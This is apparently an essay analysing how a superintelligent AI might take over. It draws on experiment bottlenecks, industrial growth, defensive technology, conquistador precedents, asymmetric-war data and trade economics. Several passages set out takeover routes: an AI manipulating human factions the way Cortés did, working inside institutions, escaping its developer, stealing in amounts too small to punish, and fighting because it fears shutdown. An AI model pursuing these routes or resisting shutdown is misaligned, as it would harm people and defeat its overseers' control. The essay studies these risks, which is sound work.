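If experiments take up a fraction *f* of a project's time, faster thinking alone can speed the project up by at most 1/*f*. A ten-year project that includes one year of experiments would still take a year even if the thinking took no time. To finish in a month, an AI would also have to cut the time spent on experiments to a twelfth.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence could run many tests at once, find quicker ones, and sometimes skip a test because existing data already held the answer. Their example of a skippable test involves Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers confirmed the theory during an eclipse in 1919, but it had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so a careful thinker had good reason to believe it sooner. An AI could also avoid having to choose between theories. Engineers did this with the first GPS satellites, which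 they designed to work whether or not the clocks behaved as Einstein's theory predicted.

Einstein is an unusually favorable example, though, partly because we forget the elegant theories that failed their first test. Planets also move in simple ways, and astronomers had recorded their positions for centuries. A molecule in a living cell, by contrast, bumps into thousands of others, many of which nobody has measured. The basic laws of chemistry are known, so an AI could in principle calculate what would happen, but exact calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of atoms grows.

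Mathematics shows how fast AI can progress when it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. By August, Damon Binder (2026) reported in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that they had produced original proofs on long-standing problems, and October's results helped persuade Christiano that progress was accelerating. An AI can try a thousand approaches to a proof in an afternoon, while each failed laboratory experiment might take a week. Rapid progress in mathematics therefore strengthens the case that AI could design a molecular factory on paper, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon one would work.

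A disputed discovery in biology is more relevant to the question. In September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company had 950 AI agents search a huge DNA database for 21 hours, looking for unusual forms of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The agents picked out 3,500 enzymes, the company narrowed these to 20, and one agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic said that such analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But its researchers don't know what the system does. They hope it can edit genes but haven't shown that it can, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

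Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had already studied these enzymes for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while studying them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his worry that Anthropic used the findings to train later models. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that it used his work. OpenAI faced a similar dispute over a mathematical result after a leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI to work on the same problem.

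The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports, in Russian, Mestre's claim that his group had analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. If Anthropic is right that its agents worked everything out for themselves, Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that the answer was already in old data and a fast enough reader could find it. But someone had to run the 2022 experiment first, and human scientists did the laboratory work that followed the agents' search. Anthropic is now studying whether AI can run laboratory robots with little human help. That would remove some of the delay, but not the time cells take to grow.

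The best evidence on practical laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

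The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a real benefit. People with AI got further through most of the steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models have improved since then, and a superintelligence could hire skilled technicians. But the models of mid-2025 did little to make beginners competent at a laboratory bench, even though they had beaten experts on written biology tests.

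### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a less exotic route to overwhelming power in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Robots could build factories that make more robots, and starting this process would require no new science. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the work and build more robots, and manufacturing with atomic precision comes only later.

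In an interview recorded in September 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez that a company with a superintelligence would probably start by buying car factories and converting them to make robots, because cars and robots need similar parts. It would also hire unskilled people and have the AI coach them through their phones. Most of the beginners in Hong's trial failed with a crude version of this help, but they had to know what to ask, and the AI could not watch them continuously. Bolting parts together may also be easier to teach than growing cells.

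Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. He then applied a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they put their output into making more of themselves. For example, if a set of factories, mines and power stations could produce a second complete set in a year, including its robots and spare parts, the economy would double every year. Nobody does this today because there would be no workers for the second set.

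He found that output could double roughly every year with existing production methods. If the owners reinvested only half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need closer to two years. He also considered a case in which people still had to do one task in 20. Robots would free everyone from the other 19, so production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

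The main weakness of Binder's argument is that it starts by assuming an AI that can do all human cognitive work and control robots well enough to do the physical work too. Current systems can't, as he says. He also expects a slow start, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time, and the economy as a whole would take several. Kokotajlo thinks doubling times might eventually fall to weeks, because grass already grows that fast on sunlight and water. Like the argument from algae, the grass comparison shows only that such speed is possible.

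Suppose one side's industry makes 1% of world output and doubles every year, while everyone else's doubles every 20 years. The fast side catches up after *t* years, where 2^*t* = 99 × 2^(*t*/20). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives 0.95*t* = 6.63, so *t* is just under seven years.

| Years | Fast side's output | Rest of the world's output | Fast side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 110 | 7% |
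| 5 | 32 | 118 | 21% |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 140 | 88% |

After three years the fast side would still look minor, so a government that judged the danger by that side's share of output could easily wait too long. If the fast side's industry took two years to double, it would need nearly 15 years to catch up.

The example also assumes that nobody copies the fast side for seven years, which is hard to believe. One percent of world output is roughly the size of the Dutch economy, too large to hide. If everyone else adopted the same methods after two years and grew just as fast from then on, the fast side's share would stay below 4%. But a country that began with a quarter of world output would overtake the rest in about 20 months, so a two-year lead would be enough.

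But hostile AI systems might not need to hide their factories, because people would want cheap goods and would pay for more robots. Binder thinks a ban on the robots would fail because some country would always be tempted to allow them. The AI systems would still need to gain control of those robots, and people could look for signs of that long before the seventh year. A molecular factory would be harder to spot, but the chemistry it depends on, which Drexler and Smalley argued about, is much less certain.

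### New technology for defenders

People would also gain new technology while AI advanced. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises the AI 2027 scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) for giving its leading AI almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences stay much the same. He notes that medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest could surely fit sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

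In the scenario, the AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and better immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so the reduction would bring even measles down to one new case or fewer for each existing case, and outbreaks would die out. This holds only if the measures work independently and nearly everyone has them, and the second condition would be hard to meet in places that still lack reliable electricity.

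He expects defenders to win in computer security too, because developers could use AI to find every serious flaw in a program before releasing it. If a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the people who predict it claim. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI can solve every problem except defence. But as long as hospitals and power companies still run old code, an attacker can target that instead.

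Buterin thinks defenders could deter an attack without being able to win outright, because an AI that already held a strong position might decide not to attack if it saw a good chance that the attack would partly fail. For this to work, local authorities must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI. That AI must also be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, or to control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

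He admits that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. The growth example shows that starting size matters too, since a two-year lead means little to a side that starts with 1% of world output and a great deal to one that starts with a quarter. Defence is also harder against a technology nobody expected. A sensor can recognise an unfamiliar virus by its genetic sequence, but it couldn't detect one of Drexler's machines that way because the machine would have no genes.

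Buterin therefore wants the most advanced AI to progress more slowly and AI in general to spread more widely, so that no single actor gets too far ahead. These aims can conflict, because a model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can also help an attacker find them.

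## What conquests by more advanced societies show

Past conquerors often succeeded without a decisive strategic advantage, because they never had to face all their opponents at once. In the early 1500s, small bands of Spaniards took over the two largest empires in the Americas, and small bands of Portuguese took many of the main ports of the Indian Ocean, centuries before Europe had steamships or machine guns.

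Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used these conquests to argue that an AI might not need godlike technology to take over. He thinks a small force with somewhat better technology and cunning than its enemies can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the region, and quarrels internally. He wrote as an amateur, and he said the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

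### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and over 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way there, Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés in the city, and Cortés took him hostage and governed through him. Then a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's own landed with orders to arrest him, because his expedition was illegal. He left 200 men in the capital, defeated the newcomers in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors.

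While Cortés was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and the city rose against them. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They survived because the nearby state of Tlaxcala sheltered them and joined them in a wider revolt, while smallpox spread through both camps. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 13 boats for the final assault in May 1521. Between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors fought beside them against 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side, so Spaniards made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of the attackers.

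Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir, and two other sons had fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who had promised that he came in peace. The Spaniards fired on Atahualpa's attendants and seized him. The Inca army held back, probably for fear of getting him killed, and for months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. He then killed Atahualpa, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals, and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

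In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize strategic ports, rather than empires, around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade, and shut competitors out. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He captured Goa in India and Malacca in what is now Malaysia, a city with many more soldiers than he had. Kokotajlo's claim that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513 is too generous, because Afonso attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, that year and failed to take it.

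| Cause | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Steel, horses, cannons and sailing boats | Steel and horses, with few guns | Better ships, but no great lead in guns |
| Disease | Smallpox arrived midway | An epidemic came first | No help to the Portuguese |
| Local allies | Tens of thousands of warriors | Inca generals and a puppet ruler | Local rulers and soldiers |
| Political division | Subject cities resented the Aztecs | Civil war over the throne | Local conflicts |
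| Deception | Hostage-taking and broken treaties | Ambush at a peaceful meeting | Less important |
| Experience | Earlier conquests in the Caribbean | Cortés's example | A century of taking ports around Africa |

Weapons helped in all three places, but Kokotajlo doubts they were enough. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He thinks the warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He also thinks the Spaniards were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before, while the Incas had not heard what happened to the Aztecs.

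Another possible explanation for why the 500 warriors would fail is local rivalry. If they came from Tlaxcala, every city with a grudge against Tlaxcala would have a reason to resist them, while strangers with no local history could ally with any city for a while.

That fits the account of conquest Kokotajlo gave a few months later in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He described a military takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. People tend to obey whoever they expect everyone else to obey, so each victory brings in allies for the next battle, and a conqueror can start with a small force. An AI that worked this way could advise one group of people in a war against another, and might never use robots to fight people itself. By the time its side won, the AI might be making the decisions.

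### The dispute over smallpox

Several readers of the post, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. By some estimates, Old World diseases eventually killed 90% or more of the native population of the Americas. Europeans had lived with smallpox for centuries, and many of the soldiers were immune. On this view, the Spaniards invaded societies that were already collapsing. The history of Africa seems to support this view. Malaria killed Europeans there, and they conquered little of the interior until the late 1800s, by which time they had quinine to protect them.

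If the critics are right, these cases don't show that a moderate advantage is enough for conquest, because immunity to a plague that kills everyone else is an enormous advantage. An AI would have the same advantage, since it would be immune to any human disease.

Kokotajlo replied that even if disease cut the defenders' strength by 90%, they were still hundreds or thousands of times stronger on paper than the few hundred men who attacked them. His critics answered that when commanders, messengers and farmers fall ill in the same month, nobody can feed the survivors or assemble them into an army. The two sides disagree about whether a society that loses 90% of its people loses 90% of its power or nearly all of it.

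The order of events gives some evidence of how much disease mattered. Cortés had already taken Moctezuma hostage and won over Tlaxcala when smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, so disease can't explain either success. It could still explain the fall of Tenochtitlan in 1521, because by then it had killed Moctezuma's successor and many of the defenders. In Peru, the epidemic arrived before Pizarro and helped start the civil war that he exploited.

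Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct. He also estimated that without smallpox Cortés would have had a better than 10% chance of success, and possibly better than 50%. That estimate is enough to support the claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but it leaves open whether smallpox decided this one.

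The caveat may not matter much for AI, because civil wars and political crises are common and a system could wait for one or help start it.

### What historians have corrected

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attacked the idea that a handful of exceptional white men toppled empires. The conquistadors followed methods that other Spaniards had worked out in the Caribbean, and they relied on native and African fighters. The peoples of Mexico did not think of themselves as one side. Tlaxcala had its own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlan, and many Tlaxcalans could see the war as their own victory, won with Spanish help. The conquest was also much less complete than Spanish accounts suggested. Local nobles kept governing under the Spaniards for years, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

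The famous comparison of 500 men against several million is misleading because the Spaniards relied on local allies. Their dependence on allies is less reassuring about AI than it might seem, because an attacker who can recruit 100,000 local soldiers doesn't need to bring an army. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies.

J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, goes further and disputes the "military revolution" thesis. According to Kinkel's (2019) review of *Empires of the Weak*, the thesis holds that guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to build larger, better-trained armies and the bureaucracies to run them, and that these made Europe dominant. Sharman (2018) argues in *Myths of military revolution* that European expeditions overseas had none of these features. He thinks Europeans expanded because they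 found local allies and, above all, because they deferred to powerful rulers instead of fighting them. In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman (2019) also gives weight to disease in the Americas.

The economic historian Philip Hoffman holds nearly the opposite view. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, gunpowder and armed ships often let Europeans dictate terms to the great powers of Asia. The two views conflict less than they appear to if sea and land are considered separately. Portuguese ships could beat almost any other ship in the Indian Ocean, but Portugal had no hope of marching on Delhi.

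In the Americas, the gap in weapons was wide. Aztec swords had edges of volcanic glass, which could cut deeply but shattered against steel. The weapons that helped the Spaniards most were steel blades and horses, and the Romans had iron swords and cavalry fifteen centuries earlier. Mexico and Peru are therefore poor evidence that a small technological lead is enough for conquest. The Indian Ocean, where the gap was smaller, is better evidence, and the winners there gained only a chain of forts.

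Daniel Headrick's *Power over Peoples* (2010) examines why better technology worked in some places and failed in others. Much of his answer is that a technology's power depends on the environment. Portuguese guns could control an African harbour, but they were no use against malaria upstream. Spanish cavalry terrified the Incas, yet Spain never subdued the Mapuche of southern Chile, who acquired horses and became formidable riders. An AI's advantages might depend just as much on the environment. An AI that could get into any computer would control a modern city much more easily than a village that hardly used computers.

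### When the stronger side lost

Defenders do best when they can obtain the attacker's weapons. In 1896 an Italian army of fewer than 20,000 men fought about 100,000 Ethiopians at Adwa. Many of the Ethiopians had modern rifles because Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying them from Europeans, including the Italians. Ethiopia won and stayed independent. Italy attacked again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, which Ethiopia could not match, and occupied the country within a year.

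In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied how often the weaker side won wars since 1800 that caused an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured a country's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and included only wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

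In 1965, for example, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Multiplying each country's population by its troops, then halving the American result, gives a ratio of about 50 to 1, or 53 to 1 once Arreguín-Toft adds the allies. The United States withdrew in 1973 without securing South Vietnam, which fell two years later. Multiplication exaggerates the gap, because the United States had only about ten times as many people and ten times as many troops. A country could pass the threshold with a little over three times as many of each as its opponent.

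The later book version, Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers 200 wars up to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its win rate fell steadily over time.

| Period | Number of wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

In the article, Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so a "win" for the weaker side may mean only that it had not been defeated. The result also depends on when one stops counting. In his book, he treats the American campaign in Afghanistan as a victory won in a few months, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. Changing that one entry would lower the stronger side's share of wins by only half a percentage point, but other quick victories may also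 have been reversed later.

Arreguín-Toft explains the results by the strategies the two sides used. A strong army usually beats a weak one that meets it in open battle. Guerrillas avoid battle and draw the war out until the stronger side's public or leaders lose patience. A strong side can also attack the enemy's will to fight, by bombing cities or terrorising civilians. When both sides targeted each other's forces, or both targeted each other's will, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When their approaches differed, the weaker side won 63% of the time.

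Strategy can't account for most of the trend, though. Wars with mismatched approaches rose from about 6% of the total in the first half-century to 22% in the last. At those win rates, the change would add only about six percentage points to the weaker side's share of victories, which rose by 39 points. Nationalism, the spread of modern small arms and superpowers' support for their rivals' enemies may explain much of the rest.

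These figures are limited evidence about AI because they compare large countries with small ones rather than advanced societies with less advanced ones. An AI that had just escaped its developer would be the small side. Small sides often survive, but conquest requires much more than survival. North Vietnam, for example, made American forces leave without having to conquer the United States.

If an AI had already become the stronger side, people would be the guerrillas. Arreguín-Toft points out that guerrilla war depends on some moral restraint in the attacker, so guerrillas' recent record might be less encouraging than it looks. In the Caucasus, Russian troops who could not catch Chechen fighters in the forests cut down thousands of trees, then destroyed the mountain strongholds with heavy artillery. In South Africa, Boer commanders chose to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted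 British civility, but as many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British camps.

Strong countries also give up wars because losing does not threaten their survival. The United States survived defeat in Vietnam easily, and its voters were tired of the war. An AI would have no voters, and if it expected people to shut it down after a defeat, it would have as much at stake as they would.

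### How an AI's position would differ

Kokotajlo chose conquerors who succeeded. He argues that this isn't cherry-picking, because three such conquests from one small region in one generation could hardly be luck. He also says that the first two cases led him to predict a third, and that he found Afonso by looking for one. His search is a fair test of whether there were other successes, but it can't show how many attempts failed. In his talk, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated on the coast, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

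Leaving out failed attempts makes takeover look easier than it is. But a low success rate is only partly reassuring if attackers can keep trying. With 15 independent attempts, each with a one-in-five chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 96%.

Geographically, people are better placed against an AI than the Aztecs were against Spain. The Aztecs could kill Spaniards in Mexico but could not reach Spain, so more ships kept coming. People can reach the data centres an AI runs on, at least until it has somewhere safe to go. They have also had more warning than Moctezuma did, and both an AI and the people guarding it can read about Cortés. No AI has any experience of taking over a country, although Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that.

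An AI would start with much more knowledge of its opponents than Cortés, who needed interpreters and learned about Mexican politics as he went along. It would begin inside their institutions, where it might already write their software and read their correspondence, and it would know who resented whom. This advantage is partly offset because a company can record what an AI working inside it does and limit its access. But being close to a threat doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. Moctezuma misjudged Cortés even while Cortés was living in a palace in his capital.

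The effect of speed is harder to judge. The Dutch had already warned Japan's government when American warships came in 1853 to force the country open to trade. Japan then had decades to modernise, and in 1905 its navy destroyed a Russian fleet. If an AI's abilities grew greatly within months, people would have far less time to catch up, which favours the AI. But governments and companies would already have AI systems of their own, whereas Menelik had to import his rifles. If those systems were loyal, the defenders would start much closer to the attacker in technology than Ethiopia did.

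The aftermath of these conquests may be a poor guide to what would follow an AI takeover. The Spaniards wanted tribute and silver, which required living workers, and they found it convenient to leave local nobles in place. Millions of people died anyway, from disease and forced labour among other causes. An AI would need living workers only until robots could replace them, so in this respect defeat by an AI would probably be worse than defeat by the Spaniards was.

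### Humans and other animals

Another comparison is human dominance of other species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends largely on what people decide to do with forests. This comparison involves a real gap in intelligence, which the Spanish conquests did not, because both sides were human. If a superintelligence were as far ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees, the conquests could badly understate its advantage.

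But the comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence about whether people could stop an AI. Unlike people, chimpanzees did not build their rival or have a chance to test it first, and they can't learn to use a rifle by watching or form an alliance across a continent. Greater intelligence has also not let people get rid of rats, and it took a long time to give humans control. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were scarce hunter-gatherers, though their brains were about as large as ours. They became dominant as they accumulated knowledge and their numbers grew. An AI could skip most of that delay because it would start with what people have already written down.

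Time to adapt seems to have mattered for animals too. The moa, a group of giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of people first reaching New Zealand. Africa kept many more of its large animals, and a common explanation is that they evolved alongside humans and grew wary of them as human hunters slowly improved.

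## Whether trade would pay better than conquest

An AI strong enough to conquer humanity might still gain more by trading with it. Fighting destroys things the winner would like to own, and people who sell their work willingly don't have to be guarded. Some people also argue that a superior AI would have good reason to keep trading with us, because economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

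### Hamburgers and cat videos

A producer has an *absolute advantage* in a good if it can make the good with fewer resources than a trading partner needs. It has a *comparative advantage* if it gives up less of other goods to make it. An online essay, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, explains the difference with a person and an AI that can both make hamburgers and cat videos, at these costs in energy:

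| | One hamburger | One cat video | Hamburgers given up per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both goods. But the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it needs for one video, and the person could make only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in videos. Suppose the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. Both gain, because the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

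The AI would gain far more by taking the person's energy than by trading. Each trade saves it 10 joules, while taking the energy the person spends on one video would give it 10,000 joules, which is 1,000 times as much and enough for the AI to make 500 videos itself.

Suppose the person sells 100 videos a day. Trade then saves the AI 1,000 joules a day, while a successful seizure would bring it a million. If the AI would lose only this trade by failing, it would gain on average by attacking whenever its chance of success was better than one in 1,000. (The essay puts the threshold at one in 50,000, but that leaves out the trade the AI would give up.) If the AI also had a million joules a day of its own and would lose them all by failing, it would need a slightly better than even chance. In this example, the risk of losing what it already has deters the AI far more than the loss of trade does.

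Powerful countries trade with weaker neighbours they could defeat. According to the essay, this is partly because most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which are hard to rebuild or take over after a war, and because no country is thousands of times more productive than another at everything. A government would also have to persuade its own public to support the invasion. An AI that could replace the defeated people's work, and had no public to persuade, would have fewer reasons to choose trade over conquest.

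### What the theorem assumes

David Ricardo illustrated his theorem of comparative advantage by imagining that England needed 220 hours of work to make a unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needed 170. Either country could refuse to trade and support itself, so it would accept only a deal that left it better off. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives the example of a dictator of England who conquers Portugal. He would still want each country to do the work it was relatively best at, because that produces the most cloth and wine, but the Portuguese would benefit only if he wanted them to. The theorem shows how to divide work efficiently, which is as useful to a slave-owner as to a merchant. It protects the weaker side only if something else already secures that side's property and freedom.

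Trading must also take little energy. If finding a seller, waiting for a human to reply and checking the work used more than 10 joules of the AI's energy per video, it would make its own. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning places we can't reach, if we could tell them what we wanted. Grace therefore thinks it is broadly wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that we don't trade with ants because they have nothing we couldn't just take. An AI could tell people what it wanted, so we would be much better trading partners than ants, though perhaps very slow ones.

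Even peaceful trade might not pay people enough to live on. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026), the economist Noah Smith makes the hopeful case that it could. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but every hour it spends with patients costs $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patients to the human.

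This works if computing power is scarce for reasons that don't affect people, such as the difficulty of building chip factories. Smith accepts that if anyone could get more computing power just by using more energy and land, AI's owners might bid up the prices of both until people could no longer afford food. He therefore wants laws that stop data centres from using too much of either.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) uses a standard model in which output is *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*. *A* is technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, so it falls as *L* grows. If AI can do every job, each new AI counts as another worker.

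Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. A thousandfold increase in workers, with everything else unchanged, would cut the wage to about a sixteenth. If capital also grew a thousandfold, the wage would still fall by half, because the amount of land would be the same. Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it might do so for many years, but he doesn't expect technology to improve forever. He guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that this will happen within a century.

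He isn't predicting mass starvation, because people can have income other than wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they also earn money from investments. But shares are worth something only while those in power honour them, so if hostile AIs were in charge, people could count on dividends only if those AIs had some reason to respect human property.

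### What happened to horses

Horses benefited from new technology for a long time. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse on an English canal could pull 50 times as much as it could on a road. Railways replaced long-distance coaches, but they brought so many goods and passengers to the stations that the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. But the internal combustion engine could eventually do almost everything a horse did, and by 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak.

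Horses still had a comparative advantage. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre it ploughs, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage, while the tractor gives up 10. If a farmer has three acres to plough and the horse does one of them, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that haulage earns $1 and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors don't need it, but that didn't save the horses, because they also needed shelter and someone to look after them.

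The phrase "sent to the glue factory", often used in this comparison, is somewhat misleading. Only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor. A population can shrink without mass killing if nobody has a reason to raise the next generation.

*What about the horses*, a reply to this comparison, argues that people are different because a horse can't drive a tractor. New machines make people more productive, and people can move to new kinds of work. AI will probably also be much further ahead at some jobs than at others, so people could specialise in the jobs where its lead is smallest. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage would lead firms to use only AI, but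 he says this conclusion depends entirely on the assumption of perfect substitution.

A substitute doesn't have to be perfect, though, if it is cheap enough. One commenter on *What about the horses* pointed out that a human body needs about 100 watts. If a 10-watt AI could beat the best humans at every job, an employer would do better to run another AI than to feed a person, even if the AI was only twice as good at economics and a thousand times as good at programming. Another commenter estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, compared with 20 minutes for a new AI. In Smith's example, the doctor keeps her job because nobody can start up another AI to see her patients.

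People may still pay extra for things because a person made or did them, just as horses still have work in racing and pony rides, which require a horse. But as *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, no economic law ensures that there will be enough such jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay enough. The demand also comes from human customers. If misaligned AIs held most of the wealth, they might see no reason to pay more for a handmade chair.

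### Four ways to restrain a stronger AI

The theorem leaves out force, so a model in which the AI can steal is a better test. Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, provides one in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. He considers four situations, beginning with the one in which people are strongest.

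In the first, a human government can punish theft. The AI decides whether to trade or steal, and people then decide whether to punish it. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs and specifies only their order. For the AI, stealing without punishment is best, trade comes second, and stealing with punishment is worst. These numbers fit that order:

| What happens | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
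| The AI trades | 6 | 5 |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −5 | −3 |

People decide last, and the AI's choice depends on whether they would really carry out their threat to punish theft. If the AI has stolen, people lose 8 by doing nothing and 3 by punishing it, so they punish. The AI can work this out in advance, so it expects −5 from stealing and 6 from trading, and it trades. If punishing the AI made people lose 12 instead of 3, they would let the theft go, and the AI would steal because 10 is more than 6.

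As long as that threat holds, life could go on much as it does now. People would keep their government and property, and they might tolerate some thefts, as cities tolerate some shoplifting, because stopping every one would cost too much. But an AI could exploit that tolerance by taking so little each time that punishing it was never worthwhile, and use what it took to become too strong to punish.

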